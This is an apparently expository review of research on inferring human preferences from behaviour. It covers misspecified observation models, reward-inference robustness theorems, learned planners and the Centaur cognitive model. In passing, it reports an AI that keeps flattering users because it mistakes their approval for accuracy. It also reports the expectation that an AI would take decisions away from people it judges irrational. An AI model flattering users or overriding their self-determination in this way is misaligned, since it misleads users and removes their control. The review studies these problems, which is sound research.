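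Armstrong and Mindermann considered several fixes. Penalising running time as well as program length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Penalising only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and penalising only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixed planner that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

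### Whether the right pair could also be the simplest

A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a degenerate pair that is 20 bits longer than the right pair starts out about a million times less likely. The prior could therefore strongly favour the right pair if it were the simplest, but would all but exclude it if it were a thousand bits longer than the degenerate ones. The case against Occam's razor depends on how complex the right pair is, and Armstrong and Mindermann's answer to that is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

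They call a pair right if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they argue that such a pair has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that counts this as a bias has to specify how large the bias is for each product and each person. The corresponding figures are trivial for the degenerate pairs, because under them the person loses either nothing in any situation or the same amount in every situation.

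They also argue that much of this detail is not in the policy. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes would therefore reflect who made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the division and have not found one.

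None of this quite establishes the conjecture, because a pair can be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. A table of a chess program's moves in every position would be far too long to write out, and the shortest description of those moves may well be the program itself, which consists of a search procedure and a function that scores positions. The degenerate description "plays like this program and wants nothing" contains the program and is slightly longer. If people resembled chess programs, the shortest description of their behaviour would already contain a planner and a reward function, and the additional information about biases would add nothing to its length.

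Another objection is that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could explain the same events by no initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. However, physicists can rule out a bad division between laws and initial conditions by running an experiment whose result it predicts wrongly. In the easy goal inference problem, the AI already has the result of every such experiment on the person, and all the pairs fit all of those results.

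The conjecture is still plausible, because people probably do not resemble chess programs. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a "complicated mess" of interacting processes shaped by evolution, and the shortest description of those processes need not contain separate parts for scoring outcomes and pursuing them. Even for a chess program, the shortest description would not show which part an assistant should serve and which it should correct. If the scoring function overvalues bishops, a reader of the code could interpret this as a goal of keeping bishops or as a mistake in pursuing a win.

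It is also unclear why simplicity should be a guide here. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and asks whether choosing the simplest one leads to good decisions. In most of science, researchers can partly answer this by pointing to successful predictions, but these don't help in choosing between pairs that predict the same thing.

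### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's preferences and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. In a later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines them as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs, such as a prior over the pairs, the assumption that people are fully rational, or something that uses more detail about the person.

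By this definition, every observation model so far contains normative assumptions. Noisy rationality includes the assumption that people tend to choose what they value, which excludes the reversed pair. A model with hyperbolic discounting treats a change of mind at the doughnut shop as a failure of planning, though it could equally be a change in taste. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the rest can be inferred from a few such assumptions and enough data.

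People often agree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests one way to tell mistakes from preferences. Christiano's table already includes what the person, and anyone else who observed them, would call a mistake. An AI could predict these judgements perfectly and treat whatever people judge to be a mistake as one. The behaviour does not justify this rule, but the rule is short and would decide many cases. For example, almost everyone would agree that a person who keeps forgetting a password does not do so because they enjoy resetting it.

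It works less well where people disagree, and the evidence from India and America and from the Allais paradox shows that they disagree about more than borderline cases. Relying on the person's own judgement avoids the question of whose judgement to use, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Steinhardt and Evans mention a related proposal to trust the choices people make after careful reflection, such as consulting experts or trying out the options. This turns value learning back into predicting behaviour, but under special conditions that someone has to specify, and people who reflected in different ways might reach different conclusions.

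We cannot test these assumptions by how well they predict behaviour. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares attributing preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict it better. But Armstrong attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and a stance that predicts well can still be the wrong one for that purpose.

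The choice also affects how much control people keep. If an AI concludes that someone plans badly, it can get them more of the reward it has inferred for them by taking decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann expect an AI to do this to anyone it models as less than fully rational, and acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture the value of self-determination.

### Looking inside the person

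The theorem concerns behaviour, so information about how a person produces their behaviour might help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

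If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she wanted to win or lose. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But we can tell the two apart by reading the code only if variables with names like "cards" and "chance of winning" stand for those things. If Alice were human, we would have to work out what the activity in her brain stands for.

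More brain data would not remove that difficulty. Steven Byrnes, commenting on one of Armstrong's posts, asked whether a perfect model of a brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there were also a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned its beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function is another normative assumption, applied to the brain's mechanisms instead of behaviour.

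A rule for extracting an agent's preferences might be much shorter than the preferences themselves. Armstrong describes a program that scans an agent's code for one component that assigns a number to each history of events and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the scanner can verify that the agent acts by running the second component on the first, it returns the numbers as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns zero for everything. No scanner can check this for all possible code, but a simple one could succeed on many agents whose reward functions are far more complex than the scanner.

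This scanner would return zero if it were run on a human brain. Armstrong is looking for a more complicated version that works on people. That version could include any number of assumptions about how human minds work, because its results for other agents would not matter.

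## How errors in the model become errors about preferences

Some of the normative assumptions that any designer builds into an observation model will be wrong about some people. If errors about preferences stay roughly in proportion to errors in the model, designers can make steady progress by improving their models, but if a small error in the model can lead to a large error about preferences, they may need a perfect model. Researchers have proved theorems that support each possibility.

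### Ten cups of tea

Suppose a host uses the plain-choice model, in which guests take the drink they prefer 90% of the time. The guest prefers coffee but is polite, and accepts the host's tea on 82% of visits. Under the host's model, each accepted cup multiplies the odds that the guest prefers tea by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore changes on each visit by an average of

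0.82 × ln 9 − 0.18 × ln 9 = 1.41

After ten visits, the expected log-odds are 14.1, or about 1.3 million to one in favour of tea. The chance that the host ends up favouring coffee is about 0.4%.

With the right model, the host would have reached the right answer from the same visits. If the guest accepts eight cups and refuses two, the host's model gives odds of 9⁶ to one (about 530,000 to one) for tea. The polite-guest model gives odds of about 19 to one for coffee, because it puts much less weight on each acceptance.

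The host has settled on the better of two bad explanations. Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over what really happens. For this guest, the divergence is 0.03 per visit if the host assumes the guest prefers tea and 1.44 if the host assumes coffee. The log-odds in favor of tea therefore grow by the difference, an average of 1.41 per visit. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, even if all of them are false.

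The host is also unlikely to notice the problem in time. Evidence that the guest accepts 82% of the time rather than 90% builds up at about 0.03 nats per visit, so it takes about a hundred visits to reach odds of 20 to one. With a more flexible model, the error would not show up in the record at all. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, a guest who values tea 1.5 units more than coffee accepts it 82% of the time. That hypothesis fits the record perfectly, but it is wrong about which drink the guest prefers.

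But a wrong model can also give the right answer. If the guest accepts out of politeness only 30% of the time, they take the tea on 37% of visits, and after ten visits the host's expected odds are about 300 to one that the guest prefers coffee. The host's answer changes to tea when the guest accepts out of politeness more than 44% of the time, because the guest then takes tea on more than half of visits.

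### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

The host also chooses which drink to offer, and will naturally offer the one the guest seems to like. This coffee lover accepts tea 82% of the time when the host offers tea, and takes coffee 98% of the time when the host offers coffee. Using the plain-choice model, the host would infer a preference for tea from the first record and a preference for coffee from the second. Either belief leads the host to keep making the offers that support it, so the first few offers can permanently determine what the host believes. A host who alternated between the drinks would see the guest take tea on 42% of visits, and would correctly infer a preference for coffee even with the same wrong model.

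*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses such situations using Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. An agent has a set of models of how its actions lead to feedback, all of them wrong. An action is an equilibrium if the models that best fit the feedback from that action also make it look like the best action. For this guest, offering tea and offering coffee are both equilibria.

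Xu and colleagues study an AI that has a wrong model of its own feedback. An AI that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy may treat users' approval of flattery as evidence that the flattery was accurate, and so keep flattering them. They recommend changing what the AI is able to believe instead of only adjusting its rewards. The theorem they use to link learning to equilibrium assumes, without proof, that beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models. They report that six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts, but this does not establish that language models hold beliefs of this kind.

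### A small error with a large effect

The model in the tea example was badly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies models that are only slightly wrong. Its learner uses maximum likelihood, so it picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable. With enough data, a Bayesian posterior usually concentrates around the same parameters. The paper measures the error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

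Hong and colleagues' first theorem covers any environment with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, they can construct a person for whom the model stays within the limit in every state and under every reward function, but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. The recorded actions need not be flukes in the obvious sense, since each is the person's most likely action in that state. They put the resulting error at more than half the largest possible squared distance. Their argument establishes only about a quarter, which is still large. It cannot establish half, because a learner who infers 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot have a squared error above 0.25.

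In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn more reward if θ is near 0, and high numbers earn more if θ is near 1. The learner assumes that the person is noisily rational. They are, except that when θ is below 0.001, they give a tiny interval around 1 a billion times its normal weight. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they act inside it less than one time in a thousand, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. But if the learner sees only one action and it comes from that interval, the learner infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0, which is about as wrong as the inferred reward can be.

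Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the learner happened to record, and those actions are not representative of what the person usually does.

### A bound on the average error

Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the model's error under the true reward function, averaged over the states the person visits. The left-hand side is the average squared error over possible datasets.

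The theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. An action that has become less likely as θ rises therefore cannot become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them choose vanilla.

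With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let L(θ) be the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the assumed model gives to the person's action. The learner picks the θ̃ that minimises L. Because L curves upwards by at least c, L(θ*) exceeds L(θ̃) by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². L(θ*) is D above the lowest value that any model could achieve, so this excess is at most D. Rearranging gives the bound. This proof requires log-concavity only of the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues also require it of the person's behaviour.

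The tea example shows that the bound helps only when the model is already close to the truth. Suppose β = 1, the guest values coffee 2.2 more than tea, and the host considers differences of up to 2.2 in either direction, so c is 0.09. If the guest accepts tea out of politeness 5% of the time, D is 0.010 and the squared error can be at most 0.22. The host infers a difference of 1.77, for a squared error of 0.18. If the guest is polite 80% of the time, D is 1.44 and the bound rises to 32, which is higher than 19, the largest squared error possible on this scale.

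The bound is linear in the squared error, so reducing D by a factor of 100 reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of only 10. The guarantee also weakens as choices become more predictable, because c shrinks. If the host considers differences of up to 5, the guarantee is about 14 times weaker.

Hong and colleagues also bound D itself for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the environment works. These bounds are very loose. For example, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98 that the person treats as 0.97, the bound on D is 500.

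Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a nine-cell grid in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ increases, a sensible person's probability of going up therefore falls and then rises. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophic inferences without anyone noticing.

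### Grids and a moon landing

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small model errors stay harmless under more natural biases. In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed one of three 8-by-4 grids. Reaching the goal earned 3, stopping at a nearer waypoint earned 1, and falling into lava earned nothing. On 30% of moves, the person slipped in an unintended direction. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed the person was noisily rational.

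Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. As Hong and colleagues increased each bias from zero, the error in the goal's inferred value grew with the divergence between the person and the model, and small divergences led to small errors. In one grid, even a modest misjudgement of slipping produced a large error in the inferred reward, but it also changed the person's behaviour more.

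The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The results followed the same pattern as in the grids, both for simulated players who misjudged the strength of their engines and for those who had not finished learning the game.

For the human test, ten people played a version with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate all their recorded games. The policy tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways, because the players had not allowed properly for gravity. A learner that assumed these players were near-experts would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-expert play with the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the share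 of the imitation policy increased.

This is encouraging, but the test is an easy one. Each improved model contained a larger share of the policy that had generated the data, so it improved in exactly the right direction. Each experiment also had just one unknown number. A researcher who adds one bias to a model and leaves out three others can't be sure the change is in the right direction, and this matters because in Milli and Dragan's example a better predictor made worse inferences.

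Both theorems also assume that the reward is identifiable, meaning that exactly one value of θ fits the data best under the true model of the person. Hong and colleagues call this assumption "rather strong" but treat identifiability as a separate question. Separating the two is reasonable when θ is the position of a landing pad, but for preferences in general it leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

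### Which errors leave preferences intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to list every error that a given model can tolerate, where Freedman and colleagues had studied errors in the choice set. Let f be the assumed model, which turns a reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the person really behaves. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function R_h that explains the person's policy:

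f(R_h) = g(R*)

where R* is the person's true reward function. The model f tolerates the error if every such R_h is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, both reward functions have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
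|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Any, provided the person takes the best action most often in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |
| Optimality | None | None |

The results for noisy rationality fit the tea example. The host identifies the right drink as long as the guest takes coffee most often, which is true when the guest is polite 30% of the time but not when the guest is polite 80% of the time.

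Preserving the best policy is a weak standard when circumstances change. Suppose a guest likes coffee best, then tea, then water, but out of habit takes coffee 60% of the time, water 25% and tea 15%. The noisy-rationality model identifies coffee as the favourite but ranks water above tea. If the coffee runs out, a host who relies on the model will serve water instead of tea.

A wrong β preserves the ranking because it only rescales the inferred rewards. The harm from a wrong β described earlier came from limited data and a prior over the size of rewards, and this analysis includes neither. The optimality model does worst. Even when it is correct, it cannot recover the whole ranking, because perfect choices reveal only the favourite option.

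Skalse and Abate also found that all the standard models fail, even by the weaker standard, if they assume the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for each action's outcomes. They call the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But in these results, a reward function that is almost right still counts as a failure.

### Nearly the same behaviour, opposite preferences

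Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors are. To compare two reward functions, they remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale both functions to the same size, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank policies in opposite orders.

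By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small disturbances in the person's policy, and that includes noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy. For any margin, however small, there are two reward functions that are almost as far apart as possible but lead to policies within that margin of each other. Even the sampling error from estimating a person's policy from limited data is such a disturbance.

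This can happen when a guest is almost indifferent between tea and coffee. If β = 1 and the guest values tea 0.01 more than coffee, they take tea 50.25% of the time. If they value coffee 0.01 more, they take tea 49.75% of the time. A habit that shifts their choices by half a percentage point is enough to make the host infer the opposite preference, and the distance between the two reward functions is 1.

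The results for the discount factor and the environment are just as severe. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor, however close to the person's, can infer a reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.95 a year and is indifferent to a deal that costs 95 now and returns 100 next year. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 can explain this indifference by inferring a cost of 90. If an assistant then plans with the inferred cost and the correct factor, it will value the deal at 0.95 × 100 − 90 = 5 and always take it. If the deal is a thousand times larger, the person is still indifferent, but the assistant expects to gain 5,000. Since a reward function can contain deals of any size, the reward error caused by a slightly wrong discount factor can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

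Wrong probabilities also cause errors about preferences. A bet that wins or loses a million on a fair coin is worth nothing on average, but it looks worth 20,000 to someone who thinks the chance of winning is 51%.

Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so designers cannot expect to get the figure exactly right. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, which may describe people better. They conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences in real situations may be very difficult, "perhaps even prohibitively difficult".

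### Why the verdicts differ

Hong and colleagues conclude with optimism about improving human models, while Skalse and Abate see a serious challenge to the whole approach. The two groups' theorems are about different things, so they do not conflict.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank, whatever the size of the rewards |
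| Possible reward functions | A family with a few parameters (one in the experiments) | Any reward function, unless the designer restricts them |
| Identifiability | One reward function fits best | Several may fit |
| What the guarantee must cover | The person's actual reward function, on average over datasets | Every reward function the person might have |

The almost indifferent guest illustrates the first row. The two reward functions differ by 0.02, so their squared distance is 0.0004. Hong and colleagues would count this error as negligible, but Skalse and Abate count it as the worst possible. They object that the distance between parameters can be tiny for reward functions with opposite rankings and huge for ones that differ only in scale.

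Which measure is better depends on whether the size of the inferred reward is meaningful. If the guest really values the drinks within 0.01 of each other, serving the wrong one hardly matters. But a guest who values tea 5 more than coffee and chooses with a β of 0.002 behaves the same way, and for that guest the mistake is serious.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure is also limited. They did not bound how much worse a system would perform using the inferred reward, because in some environments small disagreements between reward functions cause large losses.

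The second row shows why the two groups disagree about discounting. In the grids, the learner had to infer only the value of the goal, so it could not infer a large deal that cancelled out under the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate noted in their earlier paper that a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition in the environment carries any reward. Designers could block such counterexamples by restricting the possible reward functions, but they would then have to be sure that the true reward function was still allowed.

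The last row compares a typical case with a worst case. Skalse and Abate point out that a single bad pair of reward functions makes a model fail their test, even if the model works for most others. They suggest choosing a set of likely reward functions and proving robustness within it. If the true function belongs to that set with 95% probability, and the learner picks from the set whenever it can, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. Nobody has yet described such a set for human preferences, so we cannot tell from the theorems how often the bad cases would arise.

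The optimistic result is therefore most relevant to narrow tasks, where a designer knows which few features matter and can check that the model predicts behaviour well. The pessimistic results matter more as the range of possible preferences grows, and a system meant to learn what people want in general must consider a very wide range.

### People who are close to optimal

In 2026, Villin and colleagues bounded how much true reward a system loses by acting on the inferred reward, a question Hong and colleagues had set aside. Their learner watches an expert in several environments that work differently, which reduces the ambiguity about the reward. They assume that the expert behaves exactly as a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward function would. This assumption covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or whose β differs from the assumed value.

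For a suboptimal expert, the guarantee allows an extra error equal, up to a constant factor, to the expert's shortfall, which is the most the expert loses in any of those environments by not being optimal. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the shortfall. If the only problem is a wrong β, the bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the relative error in β, so a 20% error makes the bound four times as large as a 10% error does.

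The system can therefore do about as well as the person it learned from. That is useful if the person is an expert, but less useful if they want help because they often fail to get what they want.

The assumption that the reward function differs only slightly is also strict. The permitted difference shrinks roughly with the square of the number of steps in the task. For a ten-step task with an assumed β of 1 and features and reward parameters of size 1, the true β must be within 1% of the assumed value. The constants in such proofs are usually conservative, so the method may tolerate a larger difference in practice.

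The polite coffee lover does not fit the assumption. They act as if they prefer whichever drink the host offers, so no single ranking of the drinks can explain their behavior.

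## Learning the model from data on human behaviour

A designer who overlooks politeness will misjudge the coffee lover, however well they write the rest of the model. Instead of listing people's habits and biases, the designer could train a neural network to learn the planner from records of what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't work with those records alone, because every reward function fits them. Researchers who try to learn the planner therefore add an assumption or another source of data.

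### A neural network in place of the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried one addition of each kind. They modelled the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. Given a map and a reward function, it outputs a policy. They could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduced a person's actions, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

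Both methods assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. In the known-rewards method, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 environments where they knew the rewards, then froze it and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The near-optimal method uses no known rewards. The researchers first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour. Starting from near-optimal planning makes it less likely that training will produce a model of a person who pursues the opposite of what they want.

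They tested these methods on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One person was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that their moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. Each also had a version that made random errors. The score is the reward that a perfect planner earns using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of figures are averages over the six people of each kind.

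| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network started near optimality, then adjusted (two versions) | 84–87 | 86 | 85–86 |
| Exact planner, no network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

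Among the networks, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for the optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learning methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner was much larger than the gain from learning people's biases.

The table supports this for people who make no random errors. For them, learning from known rewards did no better than assuming optimality with the same network, and the exact planner beat both by about nine points, even though five of the six people were biased. When people did make random errors, the exact planner did far worse than either learning method. A designer would probably make an exact planner allow for some noise, but the paper reports no comparison with such a planner, so it doesn't show how much a learned planner would improve on a good handwritten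 one.

The researchers also measured how well each method predicted people's actions after they moved the walls and left the rewards in place. For the optimal person, the results came out in almost the reverse order:

| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network and rewards learned together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

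Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which lowers every method's accuracy. Even so, the method that assumed nothing about the planner made the best predictions but inferred almost worthless rewards. A designer who chose a method by its predictions would have picked the wrong one.

Rohin Shah discussed the work in a later interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He also said he could not formally define what it means to plan "in the same way" in different environments. In practice, the assumption meant using a single neural network and relying on such networks' tendency to learn simple functions. By then he mostly agreed that noisy rationality was a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely. However, he expected it to lead to wrong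 inferences when people make systematic mistakes.

Known rewards are also hard to find outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. But this holds only for people who value gambles in proportion to their probabilities, and the Allais paradox involves choices that break this rule. The experimenter would have to decide whether those choices are mistakes before using the tickets to learn what people's mistakes are.

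### From behaviour straight to rewards

With enough examples of behaviour and the rewards behind it, a designer can infer rewards without a planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the reward of any given state from recorded behaviour. Training minimises the squared error, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average reward given the behaviour, which is the posterior mean that a Bayesian with the correct observation model would calculate.

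Suppose the host in the tea example has records of 1,000 guests who were offered tea. Half are known to prefer tea and half coffee, and all of them behave as the polite-guest model describes. About 490 of the tea-lovers and 410 of the coffee-lovers accept. A network trained on these records will learn, without being told about politeness, that 54% of guests who accept tea prefer it. The host calculated the same figure earlier using the correct model.

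However, the 54% also depends on how common tea-lovers were in the records. If only 20% of the guests at another house prefer tea, the correct figure is 23%, but the network will still output 54%. Someone with a separate observation model could keep the likelihoods and change only the prior. This is why the guarantee Schwarzer and colleagues prove requires new behaviour and rewards to come from the same distribution as the training data.

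On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, this approach scored close to the maximum and matched or beat the known-rewards method for every kind of simulated person. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it does better because it doesn't have to learn an approximate planner and then invert it.

They also used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means reaching it, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. Demonstrations that consistently aimed at the wrong place also worked, provided the error could be undone. A demonstrator who makes such an error is like the user who always doubles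 their complaints.

These results required a lot of labelled data. The network usually trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered scores on a harder set of demonstrations, in which the arm circled a wrong position. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.50 when the arm only had to reach a goal, and from 0.78 to 0.02 when it had to move an object. When the labels missed part of the space the robot could explore, the network sometimes inferred high rewards there, and the robot exploited them. The demonstrators were programs, and to learn from people instead, someone would have to supply the true rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate these from sources such as ratings or facial expressions.

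### Centaur and ten million human choices

Psychologists have far more records of people's choices than of their preferences. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 experiments into a dataset called Psych-101, with about 10.7 million choices by just over 60,000 people (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur. Fine-tuning increased the number of parameters by only 0.15%.

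They held back 10% of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The scores below are average values of −log P, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
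| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The losses in the first row correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choices people made. Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one experiment. Part of its advantage may be because Binz and colleagues fitted those models with one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each person's earlier choices in the text.

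The other rows test Centaur outside its training tasks. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a task that Psych-101 already contained. The most impressive-looking result, with a third option, comes from a comparison with a weak baseline. The task-specific model used parameters from a two-option task, and its loss of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 from random guessing among three options. Logical reasoning was a new domain, so Centaur's improvement over Llama there suggests that it had learned something about people that applies beyond its training tasks.

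All these tests gave Centaur a person's real history before each prediction. Binz and colleagues also let it continue from its own choices, which is harder because its errors can accumulate. In a gambling task, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another task, its simulated participants varied in strategy much as real ones do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also treats predicting choices and generating them as separate tests.

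### Whether Centaur uses the task

A model may predict a person's choices accurately while using little of what the person was thinking about. Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur keeps much of its accuracy when given only a person's past choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes similar tests by a Zhejiang team that removed the task instructions, among other changes. Centaur still generally predicted choices better than the task-specific models, and the team thought it had probably learned patterns in the answers without learning what the tasks required.

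Each of these studies covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained their own models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text in stages, across 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained:

| Text given to the model | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
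| Everything | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Details of what people saw and what happened also masked | −12% |
| Only past choices and a minimal instruction | −26% |

Past choices alone were therefore not enough on average, though they were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined. The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing. This can happen when a text is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop may come from the strange format of the masked text.

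In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. The models' predictions barely changed when the trials were independent, but changed in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. This is further evidence that the models respond to the structure of a task, although the test covered only two experiments and did not include Centaur itself.

Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource but disputes what Centaur adds to a theory of the mind. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition should rule some behaviour out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time, and that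 Centaur could learn to reproduce almost any regular pattern.

Binz and colleagues had already compared how well Centaur predicted people and an artificial agent in economic games. Its accuracy was 64% for people and 35% for the agent, which shows that its training had made it better at predicting people than that agent. Orr and colleagues' point, however, was that the same method would have fitted the agent just as readily if the training data had come from the agent, and the test does not rule this out.

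In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A close match between predictions and choices is therefore weak evidence about whether a model reaches its answers as people do.

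The published Centaur paper concedes part of this. According to Orr and colleagues, Centaur was first presented as a unified model of human cognition, but the published paper makes a weaker claim. The paper describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as future work.

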